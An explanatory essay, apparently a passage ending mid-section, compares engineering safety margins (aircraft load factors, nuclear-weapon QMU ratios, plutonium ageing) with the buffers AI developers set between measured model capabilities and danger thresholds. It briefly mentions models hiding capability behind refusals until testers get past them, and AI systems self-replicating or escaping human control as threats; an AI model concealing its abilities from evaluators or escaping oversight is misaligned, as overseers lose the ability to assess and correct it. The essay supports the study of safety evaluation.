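# Safety margins between measured AI capabilities and danger thresholds

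## What a safety margin is and what it would measure in AI

A safety margin is the distance between the measured or expected value of a quantity and the value at which failure begins. Engineers design bridges, boilers and aircraft so that loads, pressures and temperatures stay well short of the breaking point, because they know neither the actual values nor the breaking point exactly. Since September 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety policies along similar lines. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level. Some have also committed to act before a model reaches that level, and "buffer" and "margin" have become common words for the gap, though an engineer would need to know much more about it before accepting either term.

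### How an engineering margin works

US rules for large aircraft set a numerical safety margin. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines the limit load as the largest load expected in service, and the ultimate load as the limit load multiplied by a factor of safety. In the current text, published online as the eCFR, that factor is 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. So if designers expect the worst gust in an aircraft's life to put 100 kilonewtons on a wing fitting, the fitting must carry 150 kilonewtons. The structure must not bend permanently in any harmful way at loads up to the limit load, and it must hold the ultimate load for at least three seconds. A manufacturer may rely on calculation alone only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the calculation to be reliable. It must run load tests on all other kinds.

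The factor of 1.5 came from flight experience rather than theory, according to *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a history by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen. In the early 1920s the nominal factor was 2.0. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934, by which time engineers had noticed that aircraft with an implied factor of about 1.5 were flying safely. Zipay and colleagues say the factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover wrong analysis, poor design, variation in material strength or manufacturing mistakes, which need their own controls. Loads can also exceed what the factor covers. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a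 gust far beyond its design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 survived a fall of 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces as high as 5g, where the rules set 2.5g as the lowest permissible limit for such manoeuvres.

A structural safety factor requires a common scale, a known failure point and some knowledge of how much load and strength vary. Load and strength are both measured as forces, so subtracting one from the other makes sense. The failure point is known because people have deliberately broken many wings, spars and test pieces.

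The loads on aircraft and the strengths of aircraft both vary, and an airframe fails when a high load meets a low strength. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), a primer from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, credits the British engineer Alfred Pugsley with the earliest version of this idea, in 1939. *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* (Larsen and Raju) describes two distributions, one for load and one for strength, with failures in the region where they overlap.

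A safety factor of 1.5 is safe only if strength varies little from part to part. Common structural steels have a standard deviation in strength of 5 to 7 percent of the average, according to Raboin. If fittings like the one that must carry 150 kilonewtons break at 150 on average, with a standard deviation of 9, then a load of 100 is more than five standard deviations below the average strength, and a fitting weak enough to break under it is extremely rare. If the standard deviation were 45, about 13 fittings in 100 would break at the same load, although the factor would still be 1.5. Aviation rules address this variation separately from the factor. For a part whose failure alone would endanger the aircraft, designers must use a strength value that 99 percent of the material exceeds, with 95 percent confidence. The weapons laboratories formalized the comparison of margin with uncertainty in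 a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU).

Some rules set the margin by listing what it has to cover. The eCFR requires a gap between an aircraft's design cruising speed and its design dive speed that is wide enough for gusts, jet streams, instrument errors and differences between airframes. One way to size the gap is to calculate how much speed the aircraft would gain if it were upset and then flew for 20 seconds along a path 7.5 degrees below its original one before the pilot pulled up. For smaller aircraft, another part of the eCFR requires designers to determine an additional factor for any part whose critical design value is uncertain, so parts that are less well understood get more margin.

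### Measuring what an AI model can do

In AI, a model's ability is the quantity that moves toward the failure point. Developers measure it with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in areas where its help could cause serious harm. An evaluation may be a set of expert questions on virology, or an experiment that compares novices who have the model with novices who do not. In computer security, a common form is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into systems prepared for the test and retrieve hidden text.

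A model's score depends heavily on how testers run the evaluation. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will appear to lack dangerous knowledge until testers get round the refusals. A model will also do worse without web search, a way of running code or more than one attempt per question. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools or further training. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, surveyed twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found elicitation commitments in seven of them and warned that evaluations without elicitation may significantly underestimate what a model can do. The survey includes OpenAI's statement that any one-time elicitation gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since users keep finding better methods after release. Anthropic's policy log (2026) still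 includes the company's October 2024 admission that some of its tests had lacked simple techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers.

Tests can also overstate a model's capability. The model may have seen the questions during training, or it may do well on written questions about a task that people fail at in a real laboratory. But weak elicitation matters most for a margin, because it understates capability and so makes the margin look wider than it is.

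A capability threshold is the level of ability, written into a policy or rule, at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known threats. "Counterfactual" here means beyond what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that has reached High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model at the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

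Most of these thresholds are described in words, without numbers. Magic, a small developer of coding models, is an exception. It set 50 percent on a public programming test as the score that would trigger its full programme of dangerous-capability tests. For a threshold like OpenAI's, a margin can't be calculated until someone decides which scores on which tests amount to "meaningful" assistance.

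### The written threshold and the real one

The danger threshold is the level of ability at which severe harm actually becomes possible. Nobody has written this level down, and a capability threshold is a guess at it. Aviation engineers can make a good guess at the corresponding limit because they can load a wing on a test rig until it breaks. No one has found the danger threshold for AI-assisted biological weapons that way, and no one should try.

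The thresholds are rough guesses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared those of the leading companies and concluded that they had been set ad hoc and with limited justification. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's, in the version of September 2025, describes how much additional harm to expect, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold at that point. In an earlier version of its policy, excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic described its thresholds as its "current understanding" of the most pressing risks and conceded that for some capabilities the right threshold was "not clear at present". Companies also revise their thresholds, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it changed the one for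 novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision was sensible, but it would have changed a margin measured to the old threshold even though no model had changed and neither had the danger.

The danger threshold also depends on things outside the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from each route of attack as a product:

expected harm = N × P × h

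Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the product of these three with AI assistance minus the product without it, summed over all the routes. This harm is then multiplied by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model: 1 for open commercial access, less than 1 for access restricted to approved users, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify. A level of ability that is tolerable when users are vetted may therefore be dangerous when anyone can download the model, so the danger threshold, unlike the strength of a wing, depends on who has access.

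### Why ability stands in for risk

Setting limits on an AI's ability seems odd if the concern is harm. Other industries limit risk, meaning the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider risk limits more principled than ability limits and, in theory, ideal.

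Such a number is hard to estimate for AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains that aviation regulators can set one because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. AI has little history, it may fail in new ways, and much depends on how people respond. The Forum is an industry body with an interest in thresholds its members can meet, but independent researchers agree with it on this point. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, note that safety engineers in mature fields may look up an acceptable value in an approved standard. There is no such value for general-purpose AI.

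Anterola and colleagues were able to build a model of expected harm for cyberattacks, but they had to fill in many of its values with illustrative numbers of their own. Even the model's starting point, the worldwide annual damage from cybercrime without AI, is an estimate of about $500 billion with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

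The amount of computation used to train a model is easier to measure than its ability and can serve as a stand-in. Developers know it in advance, and the EU's AI Act uses it to pick out models for closer regulation. But better methods yield more ability from the same computation, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. They recommend that companies estimate tolerable risk as well as they can, use the estimate to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mostly on those thresholds. That seems the best arrangement available, but test scores are evidence of ability, which is in turn evidence of risk, so even a developer that measures ability carefully remains uncertain about the risk.

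### Why anyone wants a margin

Developers need a safety margin partly because they test models only occasionally, and models improve between tests. A developer that could measure ability continuously and perfectly might let a model reach the threshold and stop there. METR found that Microsoft had committed to testing models at least every six months, and that Naver, a Korean company, aimed to test every three. Anthropic at one time tied its retesting to growth in effective compute, a measure of training computation adjusted for better methods. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, which amounts to assuming that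 the margin is already gone.

The more informative tests are also slow. Announcing a rewritten safety policy in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, though they could not show that it was high either. The company had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A safety margin therefore has to cover the capability gains that occur during testing.

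The remaining reason, which is more contested, is that AI developers may not be able to set a margin by trial and error. Aviation arrived at its safety factor of 1.5 by flying aircraft, losing some and adjusting. Raboin records that nuclear weapons designers also widened their margins after watching tests fail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper on existential risks that trial and error cannot work against a disaster that would end humanity, since nobody would be left to learn from the error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, applied the argument to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), saying that developers of a sufficiently powerful system have to succeed on the first critical try. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for people to learn from smaller failures.

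How far developers can rely on experience to correct a safety margin depends on the kind of harm. A wave of AI-assisted fraud would be expensive, but companies and police would learn from it. A released pathogen or an AI system beyond human control might leave much less room for correction, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a developer can start with a rough margin and correct it through experience, as the Air Corps did, but if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right, the margin for the worst outcomes has to be adequate before any such experience exists.

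Four questions apply to any margin, whether in a warhead, a climate model or an AI company's safety policy:

1. What is the scale? The measured value and the failure point must lie on the same one, or the distance between them means nothing.
2. Where is the failure point, and how does anyone know? They may have observed it, calculated it or merely agreed on it.
3. How large is the uncertainty, at both ends? A wide margin can still be smaller than the combined error in the measurement and the failure point.
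4. How fast does the margin shrink? A steel fitting weakens over years, while the scores in OpenAI's security exercise nearly tripled in three months.

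## Nuclear weapons certified without nuclear tests

The United States held its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Until then, designers who doubted that a warhead would work could test one by exploding it. Since 1995, the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) have had to report every year on whether each type of warhead is still safe and reliable, without test explosions. The laboratories developed quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) for this purpose. It compares how far a warhead is from each possible failure with how wrong that estimate could be.

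### Why the laboratories needed a new method

A modern warhead explodes in two stages. The first, called the primary, is a fission explosion whose energy drives the second, called the secondary. Los Alamos and Livermore design these nuclear stages. Sandia is responsible for other parts, such as the firing circuits, and can test many of them directly. But the nuclear stages reach such extreme temperatures and pressures that no experiment short of a nuclear explosion can reproduce everything that happens in them, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by the audit office of the US Congress.

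Past tests are less helpful than their number suggests. The United States had carried out more than 1,000, but mostly to measure broad results such as yield, and GAO found that designers had planned only a few to collect data on the uncertainties in a particular part. Raboin adds that even before 1992 there were too few tests to measure the reliability of the nuclear stages at any given level of confidence. As a practical matter, the laboratories report that reliability to the Defense Department as 1.0.

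For some years after testing stopped, the laboratories had no agreed way to use their research to assess a weapon. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) reviewed the QMU method in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a report for JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. They recall that many people saw the research of those years as a "giant sandbox" with little connection to the stockpile. Some critics wanted to resume testing. Others wanted to rebuild each warhead exactly as it was first built. This proved impossible, partly for environmental reasons, but also because the original workers had made each weapon more or less by hand and some of the production lines no longer existed.

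Livermore first used QMU around 2000, to judge changes to the W87 missile warhead. The next year it began work with Los Alamos on a common version. Goodwin and Juzaitis, then senior managers at the two laboratories, drafted that version in 2003. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006) describes it.

### Listing the ways to fail

QMU begins with a group of experts dividing the explosion into stages, asking what could go wrong at each one, and working down to things that somebody can observe or measure. Goodwin and Juzaitis call the result a watch list. Typical concerns are cracked explosive, corroded metal, a redesigned detonator or performance in extreme conditions. For one refurbishment, a team separate from the one refurbishing the warhead drew up the watch list, which made it harder to leave off an awkward item.

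According to Raboin, a typical warhead has about 100 functional requirements. It can have more than 500 dimensions, material properties and other parameters that affect how well it meets them. Engineers decide early that some of these requirements need no calculated margin. For example, rubber cushions hold the primary in place, but Livermore's engineers found that even extreme changes in the rubber would have acceptable effects on everything else, so they monitor the cushions without calculating a margin for them.

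Each remaining failure needs a variable, preferably one close to the cause of the failure. If a part might break, an engineer could track either the load on the part or the stress inside it. Raboin prefers stress, because strength is a material property that a laboratory can measure. The choice matters because load and stress can give different ratios for the same part. The variable can also be time. For slow corrosion, the margin may be the difference between the years a defect takes to reach its largest permitted mass and the years the weapon will spend in service.

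### Gates, cliffs and a petrol engine

The next step is to find the range the variable must stay within. Eardley and colleagues explain this with the spark in a petrol engine. The spark has energy x, and the burning fuel releases energy R in the cylinder. The designer chooses Rmin, the smallest acceptable value of R. The threshold, xth, is the spark energy at which R equals Rmin.

A spark well below the threshold does not ignite the fuel, while one well above it does, and making it even stronger changes almost nothing. Near the threshold, in the region called the cliff, a small change in the spark makes a large difference to the output, and small changes in the temperature or the richness of the fuel mixture may do the same. The same spark might even ignite the fuel one time and fail the next. The ignition process as a whole is a gate, because all that matters to the rest of the engine is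 whether the spark was strong enough.

Engineers usually estimate the uncertainty of an output from the slope of the curve:

uncertainty in R = slope of R at the design point × uncertainty in x

This is the first term of a Taylor series, which approximates a curve from its behaviour at one point. It works well as long as the curve stays close to its tangent. Suppose the engine's spark has a nominal energy of 30 units, the threshold for ignition is 10, and the spark may fall short by as much as 25. The curve's slope at 30 is close to zero, so the formula gives an output uncertainty close to zero. But a shortfall of 25 would leave a spark of 5 units, which would not ignite the fuel, and measuring the slope at 30 more precisely would not reveal the sharp drop in output at 10.

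QMU therefore measures the distance along the x axis. In this example, the spark is expected to be 20 units above the threshold but could be 25 units weaker than expected. The margin is smaller than the uncertainty, so the designer knows the engine may fail to start.

Warheads have many such gates in sequence. The most important is between the stages, because the secondary won't work properly if the primary's yield is too low. Some gates also have an upper limit, so designers have to check the margin on both sides.

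### Calculating the ratio

The National Research Council's *Overview*, the opening chapter of a 2008 evaluation that Congress requested, gives a simple example. Tests show that a detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5. Engineers design a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 150 − 100 = 50 volts, the uncertainty is 10 + 5 = 15 volts, and the confidence ratio is 50/15, or 3.3.

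The general form appears in the National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*:

M = best estimate of the value − best estimate of the threshold

U = U1 + U2

U1 is how far the actual value may lie below its best estimate, and U2 is how far the actual threshold may lie above its best estimate. If M is greater than U, even the lowest credible value is above the highest credible threshold. The Council calls the gap between them "white space".

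Eardley and colleagues subtract the uncertainty before they state the margin:

M = x0 − U − xth

Here x0 is the nominal value, and U can also include uncertainty about the threshold. For the detonator, this gives a margin of 35 volts and a ratio of 2.3. With the same U, the JASON ratio is always 1 less than the Council's, so a system passes if its ratio is above 0 by JASON's formula or above 1 by the Council's. Eardley and colleagues note that the definition is a convention and that others may leave U out of M.

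Raboin defines M as the Council does but combines the uncertainties by root-sum-square, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. In his example, the value has a mean of 8, the threshold has a mean of 3, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The margin is 5, the uncertainty is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, and the ratio is 3.54. Simple addition would give an uncertainty of 2 and a ratio of 2.5.

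| How to calculate the ratio | Detonator: 150 ± 10 V against 100 ± 5 V | Means 8 and 3, spreads of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Root-sum-square | 50/11.2 = 4.5 | 5/1.41 = 3.54 |
| Simple addition | 50/15 = 3.3 | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| Simple addition, with U already taken out of M | 35/15 = 2.3 | 3/2 = 1.5 |

Root-sum-square is right when the two errors are independent, because independent errors will rarely both be large and in the harmful direction. Simple addition is safer when U1 and U2 are outer limits, or when one mistake could affect both. The second condition is a concern for warheads because the laboratories use the same computer codes to calculate the primary's yield and the yield the secondary needs, so an error in the physics could lower the value and raise the threshold at the same time. Goodwin and Juzaitis divide the margin by the sum of the uncertainties.

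The pass marks differ less than they seem to. Eardley and colleagues calculate that a ratio above 2 gives more than 99.8 percent assurance of success if U is one standard deviation of a normal distribution. Under the Council's definition of the margin, their ratio of 2 becomes 3, meaning that the value is three standard deviations from the threshold. Raboin also associates high confidence with ratios above 3. He advises engineers to examine M and U in more detail when a ratio is below 2, since a modest correction might bring it below 1. For new warheads, the National Research Council's *QMU and the RRW Program* suggests a target of "3 or so".

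Livermore assesses each ratio under the worst conditions the weapon is likely to meet, often what its staff call "old and cold", without averaging over milder ones. If a part works least well at low temperature, Livermore uses its ratio for the coldest day, however rare.

### What long tails do to the ratio

The 99.8 percent figure assumes a normal distribution, in which large deviations are extremely rare. In Raboin's example, if both distributions are normal, the value falls below the threshold about once in 5,000 cases. Raboin describes the failure probability as the area where the two curves overlap, but that area is about 1.2 percent, some 60 times the probability of falling below the threshold. The National Research Council warned about this kind of shortcut, finding no obvious relation between the overlap of two distributions and confidence in passing a gate.

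Now suppose that both quantities follow a Lorentzian distribution, which has a similar peak but much longer tails. It has no standard deviation, so the spread of 1 is instead the distance from the centre to the point where the curve falls to half its peak height. With the same means of 8 and 3, the value falls below the threshold in about 12 cases out of 100. To get back to one in 5,000, the ratio by simple addition would have to be about 1,600. This is why Eardley and colleagues say that with long tails the ratio must be far greater than 1.

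They describe a long tail as the chance that something is "broken". A spark plug manufacturer may know that its sparks vary by 5 percent, but that figure does not cover a cracked plug. Diegert, Klenke and colleagues (2007) report in *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* that in tests of weapons taken from the stockpile, Sandia's components almost never failed because their design margin was too small. The usual cause was a production or assembly error. A high ratio is evidence about parts made as the designer intended, and inspectors have to find the defective ones.

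Aircraft makers have made the tails of their probability distributions very small through redundancy, conservative design and long experience. The weapons laboratories have too few tests to measure the tails for the nuclear stages. According to the National Research Council, the laboratories intend U1 and U2 to cover the whole range of possible values, but want M to be well above U in case they don't. A ratio of 3 partly allows for not knowing the shape of the distribution, though no calculation shows that 3 is enough.

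### What the laboratories found

Eardley and colleagues heard detailed briefings on several weapons. For most failure modes the laboratories had studied, the ratio was between 2 and 10. If those figures follow JASON's own formula, the lowest is equivalent to 3 under the Council's formula. At least one component of one weapon had an unsatisfactory ratio, and the laboratory changed the design. The change was expected to raise that ratio to a high value and slightly lower the ratio of another part.

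Los Alamos later used QMU on the W88, a missile warhead with a high yield for its weight and therefore a small margin in its primary. The National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reports that the analysis led to two design changes that should increase the margin, and that it allowed the laboratory to close a nine-year investigation. But the method was still far from complete. A Sandia representative told the Council that the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized", and in the 2007 annual assessment the laboratories applied QMU explicitly to only one measure for each warhead, the one they assumed to be the most important.

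Raising one margin can reduce another. Adding plutonium to the primary would increase its yield, and therefore the margin for driving the secondary. But it could also make the weapon less safe in an accident where the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, and a designer who looked only at the yield would miss this.

Nobody can check these ratios directly, because that would require the tests that QMU replaces. Eardley and colleagues suggested an indirect check on the experts who estimate them, which is to calculate the share of past tests that surprised their designers, either by missing the expected yield or by producing a yield when none was expected. From informal conversations with laboratory staff, they estimated that about 24 of some 1,200 tests, or 2 percent, had done so. They had not gone through the records, and they proposed that a historian from outside the weapons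 programme do so and publish the result.

They compared this with the Space Shuttle. NASA once claimed that the chance of a fatal crash was one in 100,000, but the actual rate was between 1 and 2 percent. An estimate based on earlier space launches would have been up to 10 percent, which is too high but much closer than NASA's figure. The 2 percent for weapons is probably too high as well, since some of the tests deliberately explored poorly understood designs, and the laboratories have studied the present stockpile more carefully than earlier weapons. But the designers who made those predictions could learn from each surprise before making the next prediction. Their successors can't, so their predictions may be less reliable than the historical rate implies.

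### Disagreement about uncertainty

U turned out to be much harder to define than M. Goodwin and Juzaitis required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly", but GAO pointed out that they never defined the word. The National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* found that Livermore and Sandia used one standard deviation for U, while Los Alamos used two. The same part could therefore have a ratio of 4 at Livermore and 2 at Los Alamos. The two design laboratories also defined the minimum primary yield differently, with Los Alamos requiring the total yield to exceed 80 percent and Livermore 90 percent.

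The computer codes were another source of doubt. Designers do not fully understand the physics of a nuclear explosion, so they fill the gaps with four adjustable parameters, called knobs, which they set so that the code reproduces the results of past tests. The National Research Council called the four knobs together the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion. A code adjusted this way may be reliable for weapons similar to those tested, but much less reliable for others. The laboratories also use the codes to estimate how sensitive a weapon is to small changes. The Council warned that this is circular, because an imperfect code may also give the wrong sensitivities.

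The Council also found that the list of gates was incomplete, as were the margins and uncertainties for them. It concluded that QMU would depend on expert judgment for the foreseeable future, particularly in estimating uncertainties. Laboratory officials similarly told GAO that experts decide what goes on the list and where the thresholds lie, because no single definition of failure exists. This reliance on judgment doesn't rule out using QMU, since the laboratories relied on judgment before QMU too, and a written ratio at least gives a reviewer something to question. However, Los Alamos preferred not to calculate a single ratio for each gate for the W76 refurbishment, partly because it was concerned that the Defense Department might think the method was more formal than it was.

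The ratios also do not combine into a probability that the whole weapon will work. A science council that advised the weapons programme said in 2004 that it had seen no method for calculating one, even in principle. Livermore and Los Alamos replied that they did not try to calculate one and that they checked each critical factor separately. But many adequate margins can still leave considerable overall risk. If a weapon had 100 independent gates, each with a ratio of 3 and normally distributed uncertainty, it would pass all of them about 87 percent of the time. The actual figure would depend on how the gates affect one another.

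Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006), of Sandia, argue in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* that QMU is a way to gather evidence for a decision, not a number or a set of numbers. They object that a ratio hides how the analyst arrived at the uncertainty, U.

### Variation and ignorance

A ratio can hide whether U consists of random variation, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The National Research Council illustrates the difference with two imaginary weapons, each with a "90 percent" result.

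In Scenario A, the designers understand the physics very well, but the factory builds the devices to loose tolerances. Tests and analysis show that 90 percent of the devices will work. In Scenario B, the devices are practically identical, but the designers are unsure about the properties of a material. They are 90 percent confident that every device will work, which leaves a 10 percent chance that every device will fail.

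Using two devices in Scenario A raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent, because both fail only one time in a hundred. In Scenario B, a second device adds nothing, because if the designers were wrong about the material, both devices will fail. Better manufacturing would help in Scenario A, but only better knowledge of the material would help in Scenario B.

Analysts can separate random variation from ignorance by running simulations in two loops. Miller (2015), in *An Overview of QMU at Sandia*, describes how the outer loop picks a possible set of values for the unknown quantities, and the inner loop then simulates a population of parts that vary at random. Each pass of the outer loop gives one estimate of how the population would perform. In her example, a part must score at least 9. The score that all but the worst 0.5 percent of parts would exceed averages 9.35 over the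 passes, so the margin M is 0.35. But because of the unknowns, the analyst can be 95 percent confident only that this score is above 8.97, so the uncertainty U is 0.38. The ratio of M to U is 0.92, and the part does not pass. In this version, random variation reduces M and ignorance increases U.

Some variation may be impossible to remove. Weather differs from year to year under almost identical conditions, and Eardley and colleagues say that nobody knows how much nuclear explosions vary in the same way. The US never ran a long series of identical tests, so when a result differed from the prediction, the cause could have been chance or something the designers had missed.

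### Failures that nobody has listed

An M/U ratio covers only a failure that somebody has thought of. Raboin distinguishes three kinds of "unknown unknowns": errors in the estimates of M or U, unrecognised sources of uncertainty, and unrecognised ways of failing. He considers the third the most serious. An engineer can increase U to allow for error, but no increase will help if the weapon fails in a way that isn't on the watch list.

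Goodwin and Juzaitis agree that such failures are the most daunting problem, and they warn that the stockpile has produced a major surprise every few years. They would rely on outside reviewers and on "red teams", groups with the authority to question everything in a design and do their own experiments and calculations. The National Research Council worried that QMU could make matters worse if laboratories applied it blindly, because work on a known margin might activate or hide a failure that nobody was looking for.

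Eardley and colleagues were less patient with the objection. They argued that anyone can raise unknown unknowns against any method short of new nuclear tests, so the objection would rule out every other approach. They thought that designers by then understood nearly everything about nuclear weapons at least qualitatively, and that the greater danger was that experienced designers would retire without passing on what they knew. They pointed out that NASA had known about the risks that destroyed two Shuttles and had chosen to ignore them. But they conceded that designers using QMU could still miss a failure mode.

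The disagreement is about how much the old tests had already revealed. For a warhead closely resembling ones the laboratories exploded many times, JASON's confidence seems reasonable, since unlisted failures had many chances to appear in those tests. That confidence is harder to justify for a warhead that the laboratories have altered. The National Research Council thought that the laboratories could in principle certify a new design without a test if it was "close" enough to tested ones, preferably between two that had worked. But new features might introduce new failure modes, and the laboratories had no accepted measure of closeness.

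### Margins without a known cliff

An engineer can find the petrol engine's threshold by weakening the spark until the engine fails. Weapons designers seldom did anything like this. Raboin says that in the testing era they specified what was acceptable but could rarely quantify the point where failure began. The National Research Council likewise notes that they rarely tested at the thresholds. The archive contains some data about cliffs, according to Eardley and colleagues, and chaotic behavior in a simulation may be a warning that it is approaching one. But simulations are also less trustworthy near cliffs, where designers most need them.

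Livermore organised its version of QMU around failure modes, so it had to estimate where each failure begins. Los Alamos used gates, which don't require that estimate. As Goodwin and Juzaitis describe it, a gate covers the range of values for which an expert can supply "convincing evidence" that the weapon will perform as required. The gate ends where that evidence ends, and failure may begin just beyond that point or far beyond it.

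If the experts are right, the cliff is at least as far away as the edge of the gate. When a value falls outside the gate, nobody can vouch for the weapon any longer, though it may still work. The laboratory can then gather evidence to extend the gate, or change the weapon to bring the value back inside. This approach can waste effort on repairing something that would have worked. It also shifts the burden of proof to the designer, who must produce evidence before going beyond the tested range.

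Sandia has a similar problem with its written requirements. A part may comfortably exceed its required voltage, but the requirement may already include a margin that somebody added decades ago. Miller separates the margin to the requirement, which Sandia can calculate, from the margin to failure, which is often unknown. When a part falls below its requirement, the staff may not know whether the weapon would fail. Diegert and colleagues say Sandia had partly lost track of its original margins because for years it recorded many test results only as pass or fail. In 2001 and 2002, Sandia began to give more weight to the measurements themselves.

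### Plutonium ageing

Those measurements matter most when a margin is shrinking. The National Research Council considered the confidence ratio most useful for following one weapon over time, provided that changes in the method are not mistaken for changes in the weapon. Miller shows how Sandia does this for ageing parts. Analysts plot a part's performance against its age, fit a trend, and allow for uncertainty in the trend. The "alarm age" is the age at which the ratio falls to 1. AI evaluators could use the same calculation to estimate when a growing capability will use up its margin.

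The plutonium core of the primary, known as the pit, is the most closely watched case. Plutonium atoms slowly damage the metal around them as they decay, though a natural healing process called annealing reverses some of the damage. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (unclassified summary, 25 March 2026) defines a pit's lifetime as the point when ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin. The lifetime therefore differs between weapons, because a warhead with a larger margin can tolerate more ageing.

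Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as that in the stockpile showed no loss of the properties that matter for performance. After 2010, researchers began to see some effects of ageing, both in plutonium of that age and in samples they aged artificially. The government agency that runs the laboratories responded in 2021 with a ten-year research plan. Halfway through the plan, JASON concludes that the plutonium appears to be ageing slowly and that the changes do not cast doubt on present performance.

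The summary gives no ratios, and JASON is cautious about predicting future ones. It warns that some statistical analyses of old data are risky because the original experimenters were not looking for ageing, and it wants outside experts to review those analyses. The laboratories are on track to deliver new estimates by fiscal year 2030 of how every weapon's margin and uncertainty vary with the age of its pit. A new facility for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion is behind schedule, and JASON wants it in use by the same year if possible and by 2035 at the latest. A delay of that length is acceptable only because plutonium changes slowly and the laboratories reassess every warhead each year.

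## Anthropic's buffer measured in training compute

An AI developer may train a far stronger model within months. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set a numerical safety margin to allow for such growth. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger before that point, with a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute. It promised to repeat the tests after every 4x increase in effective compute and every three months. Google DeepMind adopted a similar rule the following year.

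### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the training compute a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques. If a new method does the same job with half the computation, a model trained that way on 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

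Anthropic planned to use a new model's performance to infer how much compute older training methods would have needed to match it, since nobody can observe that amount. It suggested measuring performance by cross-entropy loss on a test set, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. Developers can plot the loss of models trained by older methods against their compute, then find the new model's loss on that curve and read off the corresponding compute.

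Developers can follow this number during training, long before any expert trial is possible. But loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, and a 4x increase may improve its virology skills a lot or hardly at all. Loss also doesn't capture what a finished model gains from web search, better prompts or software that helps it through long tasks. Anthropic added the three-month rule, which is based on elapsed time, to account for those gains.

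Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) tied the measure more closely to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic planned to track performance on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. A 4x increase in effective compute meant improving on those tasks by as much as the earlier model would have with 4x more training compute. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said that the company might replace the metric.

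### What 6x and 4x allow

Margins on this scale are ratios rather than differences. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the tests should therefore trigger at 100. A model at 99 units just misses the trigger. Anthropic tests again at 396 units, four times as much compute, and this time the tests trigger. The danger threshold is then about 1.5 times the model's effective compute.

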